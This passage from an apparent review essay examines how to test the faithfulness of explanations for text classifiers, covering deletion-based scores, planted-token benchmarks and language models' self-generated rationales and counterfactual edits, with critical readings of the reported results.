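The ranking does not hold for enrolment, where the three ratios are nearly equal. When Shen kept only the cited passages, the language models did better than the probe on that task. Keeping random passages instead roughly doubled the change in the language models' estimates, but raised the change in the probe's estimates by less than half. Which kind of explanation looks more faithful therefore depends on the task and the score.

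The random passages were in practice 11% to 20% shorter than the cited ones, which probably inflates every ratio a little. Shen also measured changes in either direction, so a prediction that moved the wrong way still counted in favour of the explanation. Deleting the probe's evidence moved its completion prediction in the expected direction in 79% of cases, compared with 73% to 74% for the language models.

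The language models also answered in round numbers, so rounding could hide a small real effect. DeepSeek used only fourteen different probabilities, all multiples of 5%, and gave the same answer for 37% of trials after its cited evidence was deleted. The probe cites one passage per concept even when the concept appears in several, so deleting that passage may understate how much the concept matters.

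### What a good score may reflect

Kamp and colleagues question what sufficiency measures. They used human highlights on six datasets and compared the probability of the correct label given the full text with its probability given the highlights alone. They expected low sufficiency scores, which are supposed to mean that the highlights are informative, to accompany correct predictions.

The opposite was often true. They trained classifiers to attend to the highlights, then compared accuracy on the texts with the highest and lowest tenth of sufficiency scores. On the dataset where this training helped BERT most, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the high-scoring texts. On the dataset where it helped least, the gap was 15 points. The corresponding gaps were 75 and 38 points for GPT-Neo, but 1 and −7 for ModernBERT.

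Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects the effect of the surrounding text, not the strength of the rationale, and they suggest calling it "contextual impact". The name fits the formula, which compares the text with and without its context. But part of their result follows from the arithmetic of the score. With two labels, a score can exceed 0.5 only if the full text gives the correct label a probability above 0.5, which means that the prediction is correct. A score can fall below −0.5 only if the prediction is wrong. High scores would therefore tend to accompany correct predictions even if the highlights were random. The classifiers trained on highlights were separate models, but they presumably agreed with the originals on most texts. ERASER's version avoids this effect by using the predicted label instead of the correct one.

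Context still matters for editing because sufficiency measures only the net effect of everything outside the rationale. In the toy model, "Iran" has a slightly negative sufficiency because keeping only that word removes "interesting", which pushed the prediction the other way. If the rest of a review contained strong praise and equally strong criticism, the two would cancel and sufficiency would be near zero. An editor who neutralised the rationale would then be left with a review in which praise and criticism were evenly matched.

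A method can also get a good deletion score by searching directly for words that produce one. Hase and colleagues treated the choice of words as an optimisation problem and gave every method the same amount of computation. Their parallel local search, which improves several candidate sets of words side by side, was the only method that consistently beat trying random sets and keeping the best. The widely used LIME and integrated gradients did not. Parallel local search beat the second-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness.

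This is useful for finding words whose removal changes the prediction. However, the score is then no longer independent evidence, because the method chose its words to obtain it. In *Tree-of-Evidence*, Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that explainers can optimise these scores directly, as Zhou and Shah showed earlier. Their own system searches hospital records for a small set of evidence that preserves the model's original prediction, then reports how well the evidence preserves it. They also cite Chan and colleagues (2022) and Edin and colleagues (2025) as evidence that faithfulness scores depend on how researchers set up the test.

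For a search that optimises comprehensiveness, the controlled edit test would be a better check, because the search has not optimised for what an editor will write. The search could still exploit the model's odd reactions to broken text, but the edits would then fail, and that failure would show the problem.

### Planting the answer

All these scores lack a known right answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, supply one by teaching a model a rule that they invented. They add new tokens, written here as #0 and #1, to the vocabulary and insert them into copies of real texts. The rule then decides the label of each copy, whatever the text says. They used three kinds of rule:

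- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

The altered copies make each dataset 20% larger. For the second and third rules, Bastings and colleagues also insert only one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model cannot rely on just part of the rule.

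They then check that the model has learned the rule, using a test set in which every text contains the planted tokens. Over nine combinations of dataset and rule, BERT averaged 99.91% accuracy and never fell below 99.7%. Models trained on the original data alone scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label. Learning the rule reduced BERT's accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 points on average, so the model had also learned to classify ordinary texts.

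Finally, an explanation method ranks the words in each test text. If *k* is the number of planted tokens in the rule, the main score over a test set *D* is

precision@*k* = Σ |top *k* words ∩ planted tokens| / (*k*|*D*|)

A second score, mean rank, records how far down the list one must go to find all the planted tokens. Suppose the rule uses both #0 and #1, and a method's ranking for the film review begins "disappointed", #1, "Iran", #0. Its precision@2 is 0.5, because one of the top two words is a planted token, and its rank is 4. An editor limited to the top two words would miss #0 and would need the top four to include both tokens.

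Bastings and colleagues compared variants of four methods: gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and LIME. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even on simple rules, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Even a small choice, such as how to combine a word's gradients into a single number, could have a large effect. In an ordinary film-review sentence, one version of gradients ranked "eastwood" as the most important token, while two other methods ranked it last. Without a known answer to compare against, a developer could not tell which ranking was correct.

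Planted tokens also expose a weakness in deletion tests. In a balanced set of film reviews, about half of the altered texts already express the sentiment that the rule assigns. If someone deletes the planted token from one of these, the model can use the rest of the review to predict the same label, so comprehensiveness would be close to zero even if the token had determined the original prediction. Bastings and colleagues also ran a version in which the rule always contradicted the original label, and the methods ranked similarly. Deleting the token from those texts should change the predicted label, which makes them a better starting point for testing edits.

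Even a highlight with a perfect score doesn't show an editor what to write. For the ordered pair, the simplest edit is to swap the two tokens, but a highlight that covers both can't show that their order matters.

### Known answers in ordinary reviews

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu and colleagues, 2019) gets partly known answers from ordinary words rather than planted tokens, which are unusual in film reviews. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), presents the same approach. The approach is to train the extractor and predictor designed by Lei and colleagues on beer reviews, apply other explanation methods to the trained model, and run three sanity tests on those methods' output.

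The extractor's selection provides a check on explanations because the predictor never receives the unselected words. An explanation looks wrong if it ranks one of those words above the words the predictor used. The thesis criticises tests that assume a model uses the same cues as a person, because networks can give correct answers for surprising reasons. This check relies on the model's structure instead, so it doesn't require guessing which words the model should have used.

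However, an unselected word can still influence the selection, as "Iran" did, so an explanation method that ranked "Iran" first would be right about the full model. A fair test has to exclude such cases, for instance by giving the extractor only the words it selected and checking that it selects them all again. The test also provides much less information than a planted token, because it identifies some words that should not rank highly but not which of the selected words mattered most.

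Both tests assess methods such as LIME, which explain a model from outside. An extractor trained to select rationales needs its own version of the planted-token test. A researcher could plant #0 and #1 in the reviews, train the extractor and predictor together, and check whether the rationale contains the planted token. High accuracy would not show that it does, because the extractor could use #0 to choose the word "disappointed" and pass that word to the predictor instead. Extractors similarly often left out the controlling feature in Jethani and colleagues' artificial data.

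### From planted tokens to ordinary words

Bastings and colleagues chose their rules to resemble real faults. Ross and colleagues found one such fault, a reliance on numerical ratings. A rating such as "3 out of 10" also depends on several tokens in a particular order, so results from planted tokens should carry over fairly well to faults of this kind.

Planted answers are less informative about a word like "Iran". A planted token determines the label every time, whereas "Iran" also appears in some favourable reviews, and the label depends on everything else the reviewer wrote as well. The planted token has no other meaning, and the model learned it entirely from the altered texts, so its influence may be unusually concentrated and easy to detect. Many ordinary predictions depend on a dozen mildly negative words, and no short list of tokens would correctly explain them.

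Some faults don't depend on particular words. A model that compares two sentences may rely on how many words they share, and highlighting those words would not make the rule obvious. Bastings and colleagues left such cases out because highlights show them poorly.

The rankings also varied with the model, the dataset and the type of rule, so a method that finds single tokens in BERT may not find ordered pairs in another model. Bastings and colleagues therefore suggest planting an example of the kind of fault one suspects. A developer worried about country names could plant an invented country in negative reviews, confirm that the classifier has learned the association, and see whether the extractor selects the name. If the extractor misses it, there is little reason to trust it with "Iran", which is harder to find, and even if it selects the invented name, the developer still has to test it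 on the real one.

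## Can language models name the words that would change their own predictions?

A user can get a rationale from a language model just by asking for one. The user gives the model the film review about Iran, and the model labels it negative. When the user asks which words caused that label, the model might list "only", "disappointed" and "short". It then rewrites the review to make the label positive, changing only the words it listed. The user gives the new review to the same model in a fresh conversation and checks whether the label has changed.

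The procedure needs no training or access to gradients, so it works even on models available only as an online service. The same model performs every step, from extraction to judging.

### A list that the label doesn't depend on

A language model labels the full review before it lists the words that would change the label, so the list doesn't affect the prediction as an extractor's selection does. Even if the model listed uninformative words such as "movie" and "about", the label would stay the same. The list may still be accurate, but only if the model has learned to report what affects its labels.

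A model can also produce a sensible list without being able to identify the words that would change its own predictions. Kalyvas and colleagues tested the procedure without telling the model that the label was its own. They wrote only that the paragraph "was classified as" negative when requesting the list, and referred to "the classifier" when requesting the edit. A model could answer both requests based on which words people usually find negative. It would then list "disappointed" even if its own label came from "Iran".

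The list of words a model gives also doesn't show which words have to change. In one illustration, the text is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", and the model lists "dull, predictable, failed, engage". The edited version is "engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience", which keeps "engage". In another, the model lists "animal", "running" and "outside", but changing "animal" to "cat" is enough to change the label.

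A language model may list words that aren't in the text, which an extractor can't do because its output is a mask over the text. FIZLE, a method by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, also asks for important words first. In their later work on FitCF, Wang and colleagues applied FIZLE to AG News stories. For 64.5% of the stories, Llama3-8B listed at least one word that the story didn't contain. Wang and colleagues don't say how many words were missing from each story, or whether a different form of a word in the story counted as missing.

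Llama3-8B still judged that 93.5% of its FIZLE edits had changed the label. If both figures cover the same stories, at least 58% of the stories had both an invented word in the list and an edit that changed the label. The model could evidently change a story's topic without an accurate list, so a changed label is poor evidence that the list was accurate.

### Larger models change more of their own labels

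Kalyvas and colleagues tested four LLaMA-3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and six Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative and e-SNLI sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other. There were three ways of asking for an edit:

- **Baseline:** the prompt gives the original label and asks for a minimal edit that would change it.
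- **Chat history:** the model classifies the text and edits it within one conversation.
- **Rationale-guided:** the model lists the important words and then edits only those.

The flip rate rose steeply with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.87 and an increase of about 12 percentage points per doubling in size. Averaged over the three conditions, the smallest LLaMA model changed its own label for 4.2% of film reviews and the largest for 89.3%. Most of this increase was among the smaller models. With the chat history, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 96.5% and the 70-billion-parameter model reached 96.0%.

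In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) compared larger and smaller models from three families on six datasets. In their results without a list, the larger model did better than the smaller one from the same family in twelve of eighteen comparisons and worse in five. They nevertheless write that smaller models tended to succeed more often.

Kalyvas and colleagues take the trend to mean that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. They may be right, but small models could also have low flip rates for other reasons. In the baseline condition, the smallest LLaMA model's edits to film reviews had a normalised edit distance of about 0.50, yet only 3.0% of its labels changed. Edits that extensive probably did change words that mattered in many of the reviews. The model may have written poor edits, or it may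 give nearly every review the same label.

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) provides a precedent for the second explanation. It found that some models labelled over 80% of e-SNLI pairs as entailment, meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. For Llama 2 and Mistral, even masking every word of the input changed fewer than 2% of predictions on e-SNLI and on FEVER, the set of factual claims. Even an accurate rationale could not have scored well on these models. Kalyvas and colleagues don't report classification accuracy or how often each model gave each label, so their results can't rule out the second explanation.

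The share of edits that fell within human highlights also rose with model size (a correlation of 0.78). This is evidence of plausibility. A larger model may simply be better at predicting how people read film reviews.

### What it means to pass one's own test

Kalyvas and colleagues call the flip rate faithfulness, following *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), which describes the test as a self-consistency check. In that paper's example, a model rejects a job applicant with a biology degree. When asked for an edit that would change its answer, the model replaces the degree with one in computer science. The explanation passes if the model then accepts the edited résumé.

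In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs agree with one another. An explanation that passes may still misrepresent the model's inner workings.

Madsen and colleagues explain that a model could pass the check without any self-knowledge if it imitates people well enough both when it classifies texts and when it edits them. They count such explanations as faithful because the model's behaviour matches them. But suppose the model labels the film review negative because of "Iran", and also responds to words like "disappointed" and "superb" much as people do. It could reverse the label by changing "disappointed" to "superb", as in the toy model, and pass the check without revealing that it had relied on "Iran".

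The check is therefore most useful where a model makes mistakes that people wouldn't. Madsen and colleagues excluded misclassified texts because a model could pass on them by changing nothing. For example, if a model mislabels a positive review as negative and the prompt asks for an edit towards "negative", the unchanged review already gets that label. Asking for an edit towards the opposite of the model's own label avoids this problem and keeps the mistakes in the test.

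### Naming the words before changing them

If models could identify the words behind their predictions, listing those words before editing should help them make better edits. The table shows Kalyvas and colleagues' results, averaged over both tasks. Closeness is one minus the normalised edit distance, so higher values mean smaller edits.

| Condition | Flip rate, all models | Flip rate, three largest Qwen models | Flip rate, other seven models | Closeness | Edits within human highlights |
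|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62% | 90% | 50% | 0.75 | 40% |
| Chat history | 65% | 91% | 54% | 0.76 | 43% |
| Rationale-guided | 63% | 84% | 54% | 0.80 | 46% |

Listing the words first led to smaller edits that were closer to human highlights. Kalyvas and colleagues write in their discussion that it also lowered faithfulness, but in their abstract they write only that it did not consistently improve it. The abstract fits the data better, because the rationale-guided flip rate was above the baseline in eleven of twenty combinations of model and task, and slightly above it on average. It was usually below the rate with the chat history. The three largest Qwen models fell most clearly below the baseline, and did so on both tasks.

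Kalyvas and colleagues infer that the rationale-guided edits reflect the structure of the prompt rather than what drives the model's decision. But in at least some cases, the model may have changed fewer labels simply because it changed less text, even if it had listed the right words. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model edited film reviews, naming the words first reduced its edit distance from 0.26 to 0.10 and its flip rate from 92.0% to 82.4%.

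The results for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model are more encouraging. On film reviews, its edit distance fell from 0.30 to 0.14 while its flip rate rose from 79.9% to 93.5%. This is the best evidence in the study that the listed words were good places to edit. But the list may have helped only by making the model concentrate on a few words. Giving the model a list of the same number of random words from the review would test this.

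Dehghanighobadi and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt on seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets. They measured validity, the percentage of edits that received the requested label. Naming the words first lowered validity in 30 of the 42 model-dataset combinations and raised it in 11. On film-review sentences, average validity fell from 87% to 74%, and the average edit distance of the valid edits fell from 61% to 48% of the text. On sentence pairs, average validity stayed at 68%, but the average edit distance of the valid edits rose from 37% to 48%.

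Listing words first doesn't reliably make edits more successful or smaller. The drop on film-review sentences is a poor sign for self-named rationales, since the words that matter for sentiment should be fairly easy to spot.

### Why the last step needs a fresh conversation

If the model can see an earlier request for a text it would label positive, it may answer "positive" because of the request. Madsen and colleagues therefore ran the final classification in a separate conversation. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured how much difference this makes.

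One of their examples is an arithmetic problem about a box of sweets. Llama 70B correctly answers 16, and the user asks it to revise the problem so that the answer becomes 25. The model changes the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When it receives the revised problem in a new conversation, it answers 26. The edit changed the model's answer, but to neither the requested 25 nor the correct 22.

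When the model could see the earlier conversation, it could simply return the number the user had requested. The table shows validity on such problems when the prompt didn't ask for a list of words.

| Model | New conversation | Earlier conversation visible |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 6% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 13% | 61% |

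These models nearly always failed to revise arithmetic problems, though they appeared to do it fairly well when tested only within the original conversation.

Seeing the earlier conversation sometimes lowers validity instead of raising it. On film-review sentences, validity for a DeepSeek reasoning model fell from 92% to 54% when the conversation was visible. The model may have been repeating its first answer, but the results don't establish the cause. One result also looks like a reporting error. When the prompt asked for a list first, the Mistral model's validity on arithmetic was 74% in a new conversation and 1% with the earlier one visible, the reverse of the pattern for all the other models. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues cite a similar figure (72%) as a major success for rationale-based prompting, but the 74% and 1% entries may have been swapped.

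This doesn't seem to explain the higher flip rates in Kalyvas and colleagues' chat-history condition, where only the first classification and the edit share a conversation. Having its earlier answer in context may have helped the model write a better edit, but the conversation could not directly influence the final label.

### Enough change, or just enough

A model that can edit an input to change its own label may still fail to identify how large the edit needs to be. This is hard to test on reviews because nobody can try every possible edit. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used small tables of data, written out as sentences, so that the smallest successful edit could be found exactly.

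In one task, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. There are 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so there are 1,920 possible combinations. Mayne and colleagues collected the model's prediction for every combination before asking for any edits. They did the same for house prices and heart disease, with four features each.

For an original case *z* and an edited case *z*′, the distance *d* is the average change per feature, as a fraction of that feature's range:

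*d*(*z*, *z*′) = (1/*p*) Σₖ |*z*ₖ − *z*′ₖ| / rangeₖ

where *p* is the number of features. If *z*\* is the nearest case with the other prediction, a successful edit overshoots by

*d*(*z*, *z*′) − *d*(*z*, *z*\*)

Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 40-year-old and would switch to a high income at 45 if education stayed the same. Changing the age to 44 would not be enough to change the prediction. An age of 70 would change it, but at a distance of 0.19 when 0.03 would have been enough. That overshoot of 0.16 is the average on income for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

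Mayne and colleagues first asked seven models for a case that would get the other prediction. They then asked for the smallest change that would do so, and explained how they measured distance. The table shows the average percentage of edits that changed the prediction.

| Task | Any edit | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% |
| House prices | 96% | 20% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% |

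Models asked for any edit often made extreme changes. To get a high price for a house, o3 in 46% of cases chose the largest house allowed, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually made changes too small to alter the prediction. They found the smallest successful change only 2.9% of the time when asked for any edit and 14.9% when asked for the smallest.

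The failures don't seem to come from unstable predictions. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for one Llama model, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation either, since o3 always picked the nearest of four cases in a separate test. In the 30 reasoning traces that Mayne and colleagues read, a DeepSeek model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if another model would make the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

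These results don't necessarily conflict with the high flip rates of Kalyvas and colleagues, whose prompts also asked for minimal edits. Their task was different because one strong word can take a film review far past the point where its label changes, so a model can flip the label even if it can't predict where that point is. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edited reviews were to the originals, but not how much smaller a successful edit could have been.

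A language model may be able to change an input in the right direction, for example by describing a bigger house or warmer praise, without being able to identify which changes are necessary. This is enough to write an edit that changes its prediction, but not to name the few words on which the prediction depends.

### Testing the list itself

Madsen and colleagues asked a model to list the words without which it could not determine a review's sentiment. They replaced those words with "[REDACTED]" and asked for the sentiment again, allowing "unknown" as an answer. If the model still gave a sentiment, the listed words were not necessary.

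The same model could do well on one check and poorly on another. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was good at editing film reviews to reverse its own labels, but not at listing the words it needed. The reverse was true on a test of whether one passage follows from another and on simple questions about where people are. Mistral was good at listing sentiment words despite being much smaller.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. They also found that Llama 2's results changed little when the prompts asked how "a human" rather than "you" would classify the text. One would expect this if the model answered both versions from general knowledge about language, but it doesn't prove that.

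The redaction test is strict. A model that lists only "dull" when "wooden" is also in the review fails the test, even if "dull" influenced the label.

Fayyaz and colleagues compared words that the models named themselves with words chosen from the models' gradients or attention. They first fine-tuned the models for each task to reduce their bias towards certain labels. They then masked the same permitted number of words in each case and counted how many predictions changed. The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed on e-SNLI.

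| Words masked | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Chosen by input × gradient | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Highlighted by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| All | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

For two of the three models, masking the words the model named changed fewer of its predictions than masking random words. Masking the words people highlighted had a much larger effect than masking the words the models named.

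But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. If a model lists too few words, or words that aren't in the text, there is less to mask, so its list could do worse than random even if the words it took from the text mattered. Fayyaz and colleagues mention both listing problems. A poor result still counts against self-named rationales in practice, since an editor would have the same incomplete list, but it doesn't show that the models picked unimportant words.

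Self-named words did better on the other two tasks, factual claims and short medical biographies. They beat random words for all three fine-tuned models, although the best gradient-based method did better still. On the biographies, that method changed the prediction for only about three more texts than self-named words did for each Llama model. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3's self-named words changed 36.9% of predictions on the biographies, compared with 28.8% for the best gradient-based method. Fine-tuning a model to classify may also make it worse at listing words. On e-SNLI, it reduced the agreement between Llama 3's lists and human highlights from 43.1 to 30.0 on a scale from 0 to 100.

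### Working backwards from a successful edit

One can also ask for an edit first, check that it changes the label, and then use it to choose the important words. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, tried two ways of doing this with LLaMA3-70B and GPT-4o. In the first, the model sees the original review and a successful edit, then lists the most important words in the original. In the second, the model lists the words before it sees the edit and may then revise the list. If the edit fails to change the label, both methods ask for the words directly.

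Their example edit suggests why this might help. It changes "This item is neither affordable, nor of good quality" to "This item is both affordable, and of good quality". A model asked directly for important words might well choose "affordable" and "quality", but the edit replaces only "neither" and "nor".

Tan and colleagues score a list by masking its words in the original review and telling the same model to replace only those words so that the sentiment reverses. The model then classifies the edited review. This test is closer to real editing than a deletion test is, because the model has to find replacements for the masked words.

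They tried lists of one to five words on 100 reviews from each of three datasets. The table shows some of the flip rates.

| Model, reviews and list length | Direct request | List after seeing edit | List revised after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B, product reviews, one word | 82% | 82% | 74% |
| LLaMA3-70B, long film reviews, five words | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, film-review sentences, one word | 62% | 69% | 65% |
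| GPT-4o, long film reviews, five words | 68% | 70% | 69% |

Models did better in eleven of the sixteen comparisons when they listed words after seeing the edit than when they were asked directly, and equally well in the other five. The average gain was only 2.4 percentage points, or two or three reviews in a hundred. Revising an earlier list gained 1.3 points on average, but the revised list sometimes did worse than the original, especially on short product reviews.

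Even with direct requests, changing one word chosen by LLaMA3-70B reversed the label of 82% of product reviews. But those reviews averaged only eleven words, and Tan and colleagues report no results for randomly chosen words. The model that rewrote the reviews also occasionally changed words outside the gaps, despite its instructions.

A random-word control would show how much of the 82% depends on the list. Words chosen by gradients would be a stronger baseline for models whose weights are available. If a model's own list couldn't beat either, there would be no reason to ask for it before editing.
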